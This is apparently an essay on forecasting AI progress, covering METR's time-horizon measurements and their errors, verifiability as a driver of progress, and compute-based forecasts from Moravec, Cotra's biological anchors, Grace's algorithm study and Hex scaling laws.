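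In May 2026, METR published a figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was the last point on the old chart. The same day, it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a new chart with an expanded set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the additions include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work, some of which calls for judgement. The times for the long tasks are estimates. Besides the time horizon, the update uses a second model, abbreviated MCI, and explains its method in a separate appendix.

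*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### Scoring the forecasts

A working week is 40 hours, so the formula from the first section gives the date when AI would have reached week-long tasks at each published doubling time. The 143-day figure also appears in the 2025 paper, as the pace implied by models from 2024.

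| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 110 minutes, April 2025 | 207 days | October 2027 |
| o3, 110 minutes, April 2025 | 143 days | January 2027 |
| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, November 2025 | 196 days | June 2027 |
| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, November 2025 | 131 days | December 2026 |
| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, November 2025 | 89 days | August 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so the forecast from the 2025 paper's headline trend was about a year late, and the forecast from its trend for recent models was about four months late. With the January 2026 figures, the two shorter doubling times gave forecasts within about three months on either side of that date. In each case the long-run average gave the worst forecast. Kwa and colleagues had written that the trend might have sped up, because o3 lay significantly above the long-run line.

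They expected AI to be able to do tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, a system that can do 40-hour tasks in autumn 2026 would reach that length in about two doublings, or seven and a half months.

More recent data isn't always a better guide, because each new model's estimate is noisy. Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026, described in the first section, are an example. The horizon in November was about 40 hours, 16 hours above her January forecast of 24 and more than 60 hours below her March guess.

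The jump in the time horizon to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind. If that pace had been real, the horizon would have been doubling every two months. But a few tasks produced much of the jump. METR calculated that without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would have been 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five eight-hour machine-learning problems, at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. METR had no reason to doubt those successes, but they showed strength at one kind of problem more than a general improvement.

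Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month, and the first model above eight hours came in February 2026. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

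*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, projected that time horizons would double faster and faster. A reply in tdo's thread read its curve as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour in February 2026.

The opposite prediction, that growth would slow, has not come true so far either. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. But a doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

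These forecasters mostly used the same data but disagreed about how to extend it, and the data can't settle that. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of trend to the results from version 1.1. All four fit the past results about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply.

### How good the human times are

The horizon is only as accurate as the timings it is based on. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several people's timings reduces the error, but most long tasks have not been timed.

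Random errors in the time estimates also bias the results at the top of the range. If ten-hour tasks are much more common than 40-hour ones, a task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be a ten-hour task with an overestimate than a 40-hour task with an underestimate. The longest tasks therefore look longer than they are, and so do the horizons of the systems that solve them. METR's rough correction would lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 30% cut is half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the present pace.

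Failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR leaves them out, and 272 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed. If half the engineers who try a task give up, the times of those who finish understate how hard it is for a typical engineer. In his November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

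None of this changed the doubling time much, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that he couldn't test without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

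Benchmark time estimates can be too low. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with estimated repair times, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. The estimates assumed a programmer who knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this understated the time a newcomer would need, especially on the easier bugs. That would make early models look weaker than they were and the trend steeper.

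How long a task takes depends heavily on how familiar the person is with the work. When METR timed people on changes to its own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems' success rates matched the predictions based on the contractors' times and fell short of those based on the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. A manager who instead compares the chart with her most experienced engineer's times is off by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, she would expect AI to take over a job between eight and 15 months too early.

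### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of expert time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as expert time rises. They used the same curve for all 26 AI systems and fitted it to the results on METR's 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line almost everywhere, but it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

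Within that stretch, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes three minutes. A system whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The bent curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores Nguyen and Fithian compared.

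The flat stretch means that AI was ready for two-minute and 30-minute tasks at nearly the same time. A forecaster using the straight line would have expected the 30-minute tasks to take about 17 months longer, because going from two minutes to 30 is 3.9 doublings at 131 days each. The error was largest for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons METR put between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the bent curve give almost the same estimates.

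Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore tracks ability well, even where the hours and minutes on its axis are wrong. This helps explain why the trend has been steadier than any single horizon. But a forecaster also needs the hours and minutes to be right, because the target task is measured in expert time rather than ability.

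BRIDGE, the method by Liu and colleagues described in the first section, instead infers human time from AI results. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a 30-minute one should take 2.26³ ≈ 11.5 times as long, or nearly six hours. This could save a lot of money, since timing engineers on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

In the flat stretch, though, tasks of the same difficulty can take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes, so an estimate there could be wrong by a factor of up to 15. Inferred times also can't show whether expert time is a good measure. Suppose a job such as checking thousands of files for the same error takes people a week but is easy for AI. BRIDGE would rate it as a short task from AI results alone, so expert time would wrongly appear to predict AI's success on it.

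## What expert time leaves out

Expert time doesn't capture everything that makes work hard for AI. If it did, METR's time horizon for software tasks would apply in every field, and a system that succeeds at half of one-hour programming jobs would also succeed at half of one-hour jobs in accounting or nursing. But METR compared several fields in July 2025 and found that AI was about two years further along in some than in others.

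### The same hour in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* relies mainly on published scores from nine existing tests. Many of these scores are a single percentage for a whole test. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

Suppose a test has three tasks that take an expert 1, 10 and 100 minutes. In the formula from the previous section, METR's assumption corresponds to a β of about 0.87. A system with a 10-minute horizon should then succeed on the three tasks 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, an average of 50%. With a 50-minute horizon, the rates are 97%, 80% and 35%, an average of 71%. A published score of 71% therefore implies a horizon of about 50 minutes. If the tasks take experts twice as long as assumed, the same score implies a horizon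 of about 100 minutes.

| Field | Test | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | School competition problems | 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months on one contest |
| Science | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Software | METR's own tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Computer use | Operating websites and desktop programs | 1 to 3 minutes | Similar to software |
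| Driver assistance | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

AI's time horizon was roughly 50 times shorter in computer use than in software, but it grew at about the same rate. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. A forecaster who used the software trend to date an equally long task on a website would be about two years too early.

The horizon grows more slowly in driving than in software, so the error increases with the length of the task. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 13 months in software and five and a half years in driving. METR used a different method for Tesla because a car's average time between failures already serves as a horizon.

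Poor tools might explain part of the lag in computer use. OSWorld tests systems that see screenshots of a desktop, and its paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But systems also did badly on WebArena, which lets them read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

The human times behind these horizons are often rough estimates. Thomas Kwa of METR, who had sat the mathematics contest four times at school, assumed that its longest question takes five times as long as its shortest. METR also notes that its nine tests barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

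### Longer without being harder

Expert time can predict AI performance only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR checked how much the odds of failure rise each time task length doubles. On its own software tasks, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. METR considered the link too weak to support a time horizon on a test if the factor was below 1.28 for most systems.

Video failed this check. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% when the video lasted under two minutes and 67.4% when it lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which, taken literally, would give a model from 2024 a time horizon of more than 16 hours.

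Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a test that marks which parts a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval included zero.

METR suspects that long tasks are hard because they have many steps. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes it fail, it completes ten steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. A larger program usually takes more steps to write, but a question about a two-hour film may depend on only three moments, just as a question about a short clip may.

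Video length isn't the same as expert time, because a person can skip to the right scene. So the result isn't evidence against timing people properly, but it does show that a forecaster can't use just any available number of minutes in place of expert time.

Properly measured times can also become less useful for predicting AI performance. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse when people needed longer, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly any worse. A system that answers nearly everything correctly may miss the remaining questions for reasons unrelated to how long people need, such as a mistake in the answer key.

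### The argument from checking

Nearly all these tests are cheap to run and score. METR notes that this is almost always true of benchmark tasks, and it expects them to be easier than real work because this makes them easy to train on. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly pointed out in April 2026 that METR's own tasks are well defined and self-contained, and that a computer can easily check the results, which isn't true of much of what people do at work.

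In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. His argument starts from reinforcement learning, which by 2025 worked on many kinds of task rather than a few. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Training can therefore use only as many attempts as the checker can score, and it teaches only what the checker rewards.

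The way attempts are checked can greatly affect how long training takes. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 10,000 attempts to produce ten successes to learn from. A test program that takes two seconds per attempt would score them all in under six hours. A specialist who takes half an hour per attempt would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

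The checker's accuracy matters as much as its speed. If ten out of 10,000 attempts succeed and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the failures, it accepts about 100 bad attempts along with the ten good ones, and training mostly rewards whatever got the bad attempts accepted.

Wei gives five conditions for an easily checked task. NOTA6 (2026) sets them out in Chinese in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("AI will do whatever is easy to verify"). The table applies the conditions to two tasks.

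| Condition | Fixing a bug that has automatic tests | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|
| There is an objective right answer | Yes, the tests pass | Experts often disagree |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | It can take years |
| One can check many attempts at once | Yes | Each needs its own project |
| The score closely tracks real quality | Mostly, though tests can miss faults | Weakly, because luck plays a part |
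| The score can rank attempts from better to worse | Yes, by the number of tests passed | Only roughly |

A task is checkable if somebody can score its result quickly, cheaply and reliably, even if the task itself is hard to do. An app like Instagram takes a team years to build, but anyone can see within a few taps whether it works. By contrast, Wei points out in his announcement of the essay that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it.

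People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. With an answer key, a grader can mark a contest problem by comparing two numbers, and a good set of tests makes a program similarly easy to check.

*Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that resemble others with known answers. A model has no answer key during a mathematics contest, but it has trained on thousands of problems with known answers. AI might therefore master a task that nobody can check if the task is similar enough to ones that can be checked.

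### Cases for and against

Programming and mathematics fit Wei's argument well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover those two fields. Epoch AI attributes this partly to how easily answers can be checked in those fields, and warns that other fields may not have seen the same speed-up. WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no clear acceleration. Companies had not focused their training on problems of that form, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier scores, too few to detect a moderate change.

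However, AI companies chose to work on programming and mathematics, which have obvious commercial or scientific value. The tasks that were easier to check also received more effort, so Epoch AI's comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

Wei's argument also includes no dates. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments in 2025 for a large jump on easily checked programming tasks. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no large jumps. A forecaster who relied on checkability would have chosen the right field but overestimated the pace.

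Checkability doesn't explain why AI has lagged at computer use. A program can check whether an AI system has changed a setting or filled in an online form, so these tasks are about as checkable as programming. Yet in 2025 the time horizon for them was 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming. The cause may be the difficulty of reading a screen or a shortage of training examples.

Conversation is an exception in the other direction. No program can reliably score a conversation, yet chatbots conversed fluently by 2023, when the best models had programming horizons of minutes. Language models learned to converse largely by imitating human writing, which doesn't require scoring. Wei's argument covers learning by trial and error, so it can't predict when AI will master skills that it can copy from a large supply of examples.

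### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, METR tested AI on work that is harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them, drawing on coverage in *MIT Technology Review*.

In one study, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but they rated the design work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar must therefore be lower than what a useful design requires.

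In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This gap is the more striking one because a person can probably read and rate a short argument in minutes, while the best models by then could finish programming tasks that take a person a week.

Both results are consistent with Wei's argument. Reinforcement learning needs many reliable scores, which are hard to get from busy researchers or from opinions about philosophy. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks, was not surprised that models fell short.

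But the results don't isolate checkability as the cause. That would take pairs of tasks that need the same expert time and differ only in how easily someone can check the result. Designing a good evaluation also differs from fixing a bug because it calls for new ideas and draws on experience of failed evaluations that METR's staff may never have written down. Two kinds of task are also a small sample.

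Political science offers a closer comparison, because both tasks come from the same field. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Choosing a question probably takes less time than designing the study, so expert time would predict that AI would outdo him at choosing questions first.

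Ease of checking may explain this difference. Researchers largely agree on what makes a study sound, such as a fair comparison group, while the value of a question may not become clear for years. But judging a study's design takes an expert and can't be done in seconds, so AI's success at it shows that AI can do tasks that fall well short of Wei's conditions.

According to analyses that Hall and Myers cite, AI is also ahead of experts at one kind of research judgement, choosing experiments. In these analyses, AI's ability to direct its own research is above a human expert baseline and is estimated to have doubled every three months since December 2025. Choosing experiments is easier to learn by trial and error than choosing a question, because a researcher who picks the wrong experiment finds out when the results come in.

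### Scores on tests and results at work

If tests favour checkable tasks, AI should do worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original set. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

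A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, AI would manage real work of a given length about 18 months after it manages test tasks of that length. Naam thinks this understates the delay for longer tasks, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

Naam's comparison has two weak points. Its benchmark horizons are estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's measurements. The human times may also refer to different people. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need, the large difference METR found between maintainers and outside contractors could account for much of the gap without AI being any worse at real work.

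### Looking for the missing factor

If something besides expert time makes a task hard, there should be a pattern to the tasks where AI does much better or worse than expert time predicts. The study in the first section that had GPT-5.4 mark METR's tasks on about 25 features looked for such patterns. GPT-5.4 answered mostly yes-or-no questions about each task while working inside the task's own software environment, where it could read the files and run the tools. The study then compared these answers with how much better or worse than predicted two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models did on the tasks.

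Before running the full analysis, the researcher named three combinations of features as the most promising:

- the system can cheaply estimate its own score, and the task needs no new ideas
- both of these hold, and the task is purely software engineering
- the system can improve its answer in small steps using known methods, or the task is routine

All three effects were small, and one was in the wrong direction. Only one of the other features passed a significance test, and it did so barely and on just one of three measures. Systems did slightly better when known methods were enough to solve the task.

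This is weak evidence against Wei's argument, because every task in METR's set has an automatic score. The tasks differed in whether a system could see its score while working. The researcher still believes that AI is much stronger at some kinds of task than at others, and suspects that tasks resembling a model's training data are easier for it.

METR found no significant relationship between the price range of a programming job and the success rate of OpenAI's o1, even though a job that pays thousands of dollars is presumably harder than one that pays $50. The jobs came from SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, which consists of real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each with the amount the client paid.

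This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need the same skills as other software tests where expert time does predict success. One possible reason is that a job's price also reflects how urgent it is and how much the client can afford. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" in dollars from such data.

A third proposal, from 2026, would measure what a task costs today when people and AI do it together:

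cost = hourly wage × hours of human work + cost of running the AI

Measuring difficulty by cost has practical advantages over timing people. Professionals dislike doing long jobs without AI help, and testers couldn't obtain human timings for MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks with precise specifications. If people can use AI as they normally would, more of them will agree to take part. Cost also covers jobs that several people share, and it gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

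The cost of a task falls as AI improves, even though the task stays the same. Suppose an engineer earning $100 an hour needs six hours and $150 of AI use to build a billing system, for a total of $750. A year later, with a better model, she needs two hours and $50 of AI use, for a total of $250. On this measure, the job is now a third as difficult. The proposal deals with this problem by keeping a separate set of tasks for each date, with the costs at that date, but a forecaster then has no single scale on which to draw a trend.

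Cost also has some of the circularity described in the first section, because it depends on how much of the job AI can already do. Its supporters have not yet shown that it predicts AI's success better than time does. SWE-Lancer's prices, a rough market version of labour cost, are a reason for caution.

The same proposal includes recording several numbers for each task, such as its cost, its value to a client and the amount of help people had to give the AI. Together they might explain more than any one of them alone, but they would be much harder to interpret.

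### Measuring checkability in advance

Forecasters could have collected most of these numbers before AI succeeded. The freelance prices existed before o1 attempted the jobs, and GPT-5.4 labeled task features, such as whether a scoring tool was available, that anyone could have noted when METR wrote the tasks. Measuring combined cost requires someone to complete the job with AI's help, but AI doesn't have to do the job alone. But the numbers that were easiest to collect predicted little.

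Checkability has the stronger argument behind it, but nobody has an agreed way to measure it. One option is to time people twice:

check ratio = expert time to check a result ÷ expert time to produce it

The ratio of the time it takes to check an answer to the time it takes to produce it would be well below one for a completed sudoku, about one for a 900-digit sum, and above one for an article full of facts. Forecasters can measure this ratio without an AI system. But it can change after the forecast, since somebody may write the missing tests or collect an answer key, so a forecaster would have to predict that work as well.

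Programs have been able to tell instantly who has won a game of checkers, chess or Go since at least the 1950s. The three games are equally easy to check, yet AI mastered checkers 22 years before Go. Checkability therefore can't predict when AI will master checkable tasks, or in what order.

A forecaster could choose which trend to use based on whether a task is checkable. For checkable tasks she can extend METR's time-horizon trend, and for the rest she needs a slower trend, drawn from work that people have to judge. Matt Putz, a co-author of METR's November update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI's internal figures from June to October 2026 are a start, but they cover only four months, which is little more than one doubling at METR's pace.

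## How much computing a task needs

The amount of computing a task needs could in principle measure the difficulty of any task, even one that no expert has ever finished. We can count the arithmetic operations a program uses, and researchers have tried to count the brain's operations too. But "the computing a task needs" can mean three different numbers, which forecasters learn at different times.

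| Number | Example | When forecasters can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent compute: what a computer would need to match a human brain | 10¹⁴ operations a second (Moravec) | Decades before AI succeeds |
| Training compute: what a successful system happened to use | 1.6 × 10²³ operations for AlphaGo Zero | Only after it succeeds |
| Required compute: the least that a given method needs to reach a stated standard | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations for perfect play on a small Hex board | Once the method exists and works on smaller versions of the task |

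Brain-equivalent compute is the only measure of a task's computing needs that is available far in advance. But it describes the whole brain, so it is the same for chess, plumbing and law and can't be used to predict which AI will master first.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec reached his figure in 1998 by comparing the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs that do a similar job.

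1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or one thirtieth of a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured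 Kasparov's efficiency and one thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

To estimate a date, Moravec asked when a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 5 × 10⁸, so reaching 10¹⁴ would take 17.6 doublings. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the date would be 2033, 2024 or 2016, respectively. Moravec predicted the 2020s.

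His earlier estimates, which he lists in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), had been much lower.

| Made in | Brain-equivalent compute (operations a second) | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, after ten years and a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Moravec's predicted date hardly changed, because he had also found that the price of computing was falling faster than he had thought.

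The hardware became available roughly when predicted. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,999 in January 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, but a robot carrying one still can't do a plumber's job.

Training compute passed Moravec's mark much earlier, as Carey (2018) noted in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first 18 years. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go only by playing itself, used nearly three times as many and could only play Go. Carey also found that published estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail was simulated, a range wide enough to be compatible with almost any date.

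Moravec drew on thirty years of experience with robot vision to rank a few tasks by the computing they need. Following a white line took a million instructions a second, following a road took 100 million, and finding objects in a cluttered bin took 10 billion. That last figure is one three-hundredth of the computing that Deep Blue used, so AI should have mastered finding objects in clutter well before championship chess. But chess programmers had far faster machines than robotics researchers, and the ranking doesn't show who will pay for the computing.

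### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the comparison with the brain to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then estimated when somebody could afford it.

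Most of her weight went on this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed the model would need ten times as many because its design would be cruder. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, which she estimated at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α are constants, estimated from existing networks, used to calculate the number of training examples from the number of parameters.

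H, the effective horizon, is the length of one example, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. If K and α are both 1 and each example lasts 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² operations.

Cotra called H, the horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls can learn from examples no longer than a call. But some abilities may have evolved because of benefits that took years to appear, and a model might need examples that long to learn them. She therefore considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and split them into short, medium and long.

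She also used three direct comparisons with biology:

- **Lifetime:** a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. Her median was 10,000 times higher, since she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people.
- **Evolution:** this counts the operations in all the nervous systems that led to humans, treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm.
- **Genome:** the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but training takes very long examples.

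Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives the medians and weights. The last two columns of the table below show a simplified calculation of when each level would be reached. The calculation starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 10²³ operations, and assumes that effective compute then grows at a constant rate. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

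| Anchor | Median operations | Weight | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. Cotra's own model was more cautious than constant growth. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and eventually level off, that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, and that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She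 rounded the median to 2050.

### Why 2050 was probably too late

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these assumptions with what happened. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. It grew 10.7 times a year, because physical computing grew 3.6 times and better algorithms made each operation three times as useful each year. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its predicted date moved to 2030.

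The growth rate matters more than the anchor. An anchor that is ten times too low shifts the forecast by one year if growth is 10.7 times a year, and by 1.8 years if it is 3.6 times. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, yet their forecasts in the last column of the table are only 12 years apart. Critics of the forecast spent much of their effort on the anchors, which were the strangest part of it.

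None of this confirms the anchors themselves. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had happened by then. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight, though, and at that rate effective compute will reach the anchors with most of the weight from 2029 on.

Cotra said that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 study of AlexNet, the network that sharply cut the ImageNet error rate in 2012. By 2019 a newer network could match AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can do yet. Later research found instead that the compute needed falls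 much faster for levels of performance at the frontier than for levels that AI reached long ago, where researchers have already found most of the easy efficiency gains.

### Hardware and algorithms in six fields

Grace's 2013 study, which Cotra chose not to examine in detail, had already found some evidence of this. Grace studied competitions in Boolean satisfiability, in which programs search for a way to make a long logical formula true. She grouped types of randomly generated problem by how long the best programs had taken to solve them. Solving time fell by 76% a year on types that had taken more than 100 seconds, but rose on types that had taken less than a second. The pattern held only for the easier problems of each type, so the evidence is weak.

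Her six fields were satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning.

| Task | Rate of progress | Share due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half, with very noisy data |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulation | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
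| Planning and scheduling | Some programs doubled in speed every year on the same hardware | None |
| Satisfiability | 5% to 15% a year | Not separated |
| Machine learning | Steeply shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace warned that people tend to draw attention to a problem after progress on it has been fast. The physics and scheduling figures have that weakness. Figures from competitions are more reliable because competitions choose their problems in advance.

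For games, Grace asked how many rating points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points. A Swedish rating list allowed a check in 2008, when it moved to computers with twice the speed, four times as many processor cores and a newer operating system. The average program gained 120 points, but other comparisons suggested that the extra cores and the operating system accounted for at least 90 of them, which leaves 30 or fewer for speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, these estimates imply that hardware contributed between zero and 40 of the 50 points that chess programs gained each year. Grace's estimate of "about half" is near the middle of this wide range.

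Go programs gained around 100 rating points per doubling of computing power, and less as they grew stronger. Even if the gain had stayed at 100, matching AlphaGo's lead of about 1,080 points over earlier programs would have taken eleven doublings, or 16 to 22 years of hardware improvement. A forecast based only on hardware would have been too late by at least that much.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

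The cleanest forecast from compute comes from Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because the board can be any size without changing the rules. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying network size and training time. He saved 2,800 versions during training and played them against each other. He set the top of the rating scale at zero using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

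On every board, strength first stayed flat, then rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and finally levelled off at perfect play. One formula described the rising part for all seven boards:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × board width − 4,400

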